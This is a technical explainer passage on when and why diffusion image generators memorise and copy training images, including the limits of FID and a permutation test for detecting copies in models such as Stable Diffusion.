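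In another experiment, two models trained on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA faces, and each pair of pictures started from the same random noise. Early in training, the two models produced nearly identical pictures. Since they had no training images in common, what they had learned came from faces in general. Once the models began copying training images, their pictures became less like each other and more like their own training sets. Attri and Guth's classifiers, by contrast, disagreed about new photographs even though they had memorised the same random labels.

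The models can agree and still produce poor pictures. Some of the early faces were inconsistent, as expected from a model that has learned local detail but not yet how a whole face fits together. Favero and colleagues studied this with artificial strings of symbols that follow a known grammar. Below about 4,096 training strings, the model produced valid strings only when it was copying. With too little data, early stopping avoids copies but leaves the output faulty.

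Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image generator, showed the same sequence when its training was continued on 8,192 captioned web images. After 8,192 steps, or 16 passes through the set, the generated images were about as similar to their nearest training images as images in the collection are to each other. After 512 passes, the similarity had doubled and some generated images were recognisable copies.

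### Larger models copy sooner

Bonnaire and colleagues compared networks with 1, 4 and 16 million weights, each with twice as many channels per layer as the one before. Doubling the width halved both the time until good pictures appeared and the time until copying began. The number of faces needed for a useful gap between these times therefore stayed about the same, at least over this narrow range.

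When training runs for a fixed number of steps, a network twice as wide can copy a set twice as large if it starts copying in half the time. Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern on ImageNet in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*. They trained networks with 6.7 to 83 million weights on between 10 and 100,000 images. When the set was small, nearly every generated image was a copy. The share of copies fell to about half when the set reached a quarter of a critical size, and to zero just above that size. The critical size grew roughly in proportion to the network's width.

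Just above the critical training set size, the model generated new but blurred images, and FID was worse than for somewhat smaller sets, where the model copied training images. FID improved again as the set grew further.

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, found that near the transition from memorisation to generalisation, models repeatedly generated some pictures that matched nothing in their training sets. For example, a model trained on shirts with two sleeves or none generated a shirt with one sleeve. A search for copies of training images would count these pictures as new, even though the model kept producing the same few pictures, much as it does when it copies.

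Buchanan and colleagues proposed a way to predict the size at which a model starts to mostly copy its training examples. They compared the training loss of a model that stores as many examples as its size allows with that of a model that has learned the true distribution. Models should mostly copy once the storing model has the lower loss. The prediction was accurate for models trained on synthetic data, where the true distribution is known. The true distribution of photographs is unknown, so the method does not directly apply to them.

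Marion and Wu trained networks of 3 to 201 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Larger networks copied sooner but produced better pictures before copying began. This counts against the older view that a generator avoids copying because it is too small to store its training set, since a smaller network would also produce worse pictures. Marion and Wu argue that generators trained on large datasets do not copy largely because more data delays copying and training stops early. Their experiments support this for sets of up to 16,384 images, but extending it to web-scale sets assumes that the delay stays proportional to the amount of data over a much larger range. Their explanation also does not account for the individual images that large public generators do copy.

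### Why quality scores miss copying

Marion and Wu found that FID, a score for the quality of generated pictures, was almost the same whether measured against training or test images, even as their model went from making new pictures to copying training images. Training and test images come from the same source, so a set of copied training images resembles the test images about as closely as another real sample would. The loss on test images did show the copying, but it is a poor guide to how good the pictures look.

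Their FID also improved, worsened and improved again during training, whether measured against the training images or the test images. They could not explain this and did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet. Favero and colleagues had found that FID was lowest around when copying began. A minimum in FID is therefore not a reliable signal to stop training.

Copied training images can even improve a generator's FID. In *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2026) divided 500 magnetic resonance slices each of brains, knees and spines into training and test sets. They then replaced 5%, 15%, 30% or 45% of the test slices with training slices, some of them slightly altered. Both FID and another standard measure, maximum mean discrepancy, improved as the share of duplicates rose. A hospital that chose a generator by these scores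 could therefore choose one that reproduces its patients' scans.

Those duplicates were planted, not produced by a generator, so the experiment shows how the scores respond to copies but not how often models produce them. Deo and colleagues also built a score for individual slices, which compares a slice's similarity to its nearest training slice with the similarity usually found between random halves of the training set. It separated planted duplicates from other slices almost perfectly when the copies were exact, slightly noisy or changed in brightness. It was much less accurate for mirrored copies, which many near-duplicate searches also handle poorly.

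### Using held-out images to detect copying

Held-out images can expose copying if each generated picture is checked individually. For each one, a program finds the nearest image in a pool with equal numbers of training and held-out images. If the model has memorised nothing, the nearest image should be a training image about half the time.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, turn this into an exact statistical test:

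1. Compute a score for how much more closely the generated pictures match the training images than the held-out ones.
2. Pool the real images, deal them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and compute the score as if one of these were the training set.
3. Repeat this 199 times.
4. Count the shuffles with a score at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 200. The result is the p-value.

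If the model has no preference for particular training images, the real labels behave like another random shuffle, and the p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. This holds for any score and any number of images, provided the held-out images are a random split from the same pool. If none of the shuffles matches the real score, the p-value is 0.005. Near-duplicates across the split would hide copying, because a copied training image would also be close to a held-out one.

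Majhi and Bagchi tested the method on small diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10. Each model was trained for 100,000 steps, except one that was trained for longer. They generated 500 images from each model and counted an image as a copy if it lay within a quarter of the usual distance between neighbouring real images. The score they recommend measures overlap only at distances short enough for near-duplicates.

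| Training images | Copies among 500 pictures | Different images copied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 1,000, trained for 300,000 steps | 24 | 21 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

The choice of score matters as much as the shuffling. A model's pictures can resemble its training images without reproducing any of them, and a score based on the nearest image can detect this. Among 24 generators that copied essentially nothing, the share of pictures nearest a training image gave a significant result for 7, while a count of near-duplicates gave none. The count was better at finding a few real copies. When Majhi and Bagchi planted 10 copies among 500 pictures, the count detected them in every trial, while the nearest-image score needed about 50 copies.

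An older test for copying, published in 2020, flagged 10 of the same 24 generators. It checks whether generated images lie closer to the training set than held-out images do, which can happen even if the model never saw the training set. Majhi and Bagchi show this with random points instead of images. Their model placed its points too close to the middle of the data, which put them nearer to every real point, so the older test reported copying although the model had never used the training points. The shuffling test gave a p-value of 0.91, which is no evidence of copying.

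### Copying in large public generators

By 2023 researchers had shown that public generators, including Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, could reproduce some of their training images. Web collections contain some pictures many times, which may explain why models trained on hundreds of millions of images can copy some of them even though more data delays copying. An image that appears 1,000 times among 100 million makes up the same share of the training data as a single image among 100,000. By Favero and colleagues' argument, a network should therefore start to copy it about 1,000 times sooner than an image that appears once in the same collection. This prediction extends their reasoning beyond their experiments, which varied the size of the training set and not the number of repeats. Removing duplicates before training was an early countermeasure.

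Repeating training data does not guarantee that a model will copy it. Majhi and Bagchi took their comparison images for Stable Diffusion from the most duplicated captions in its training data, and the model had not memorised those images.

The held-out test is harder to apply to Stable Diffusion because its developers set aside no random sample of images. Majhi and Bagchi instead used training images that the model had not memorised in place of held-out ones. The test is then exact only if those images are comparable with the memorised ones in every relevant way, and one of Majhi and Bagchi's checks gave evidence that they were not.

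Testing whether a model has memorised a single image is harder still. One method is to generate pictures from the image's caption and check whether they resemble the image more than they resemble random ones. This method wrongly flagged 596 (25%) of 2,365 images that the model had not memorised, because a picture generated from "a red barn in snow" will resemble a photograph of a red barn in snow whether or not the model has memorised the photograph.

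Majhi and Bagchi generated pictures from the captions of each suspect image and 300 other images, then compared how closely the pictures matched their originals. This identified 36 of 61 images that earlier researchers had found to be memorised, with at most 5% of discoveries expected to be false. Most of the copying was in layout. Only 39 of the 1,826 pictures generated from prompts known to trigger copying were pixel-level copies, and these came from five images.

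Comparing a generated picture only with the training image paired with its caption can miss copying altogether. Stable Diffusion 2 often reproduces a layout that many training images share. When the test compared generated pictures only with their captions' own images, it found no memorised images on its list of suspected images, although 1,184 of the 1,576 pictures copied some image on that list.

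The test also measures attempts to prevent copying more strictly. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, adding random words to the prompts cut the number of identified images from 36 to 11, and adjusting the numerical form of the prompts cut it to zero. The count fell to zero because the typical picture no longer resembled the original, but at least one picture still came close to the original for 21 of the 61 images, and for 9 when the adjustment was stronger.
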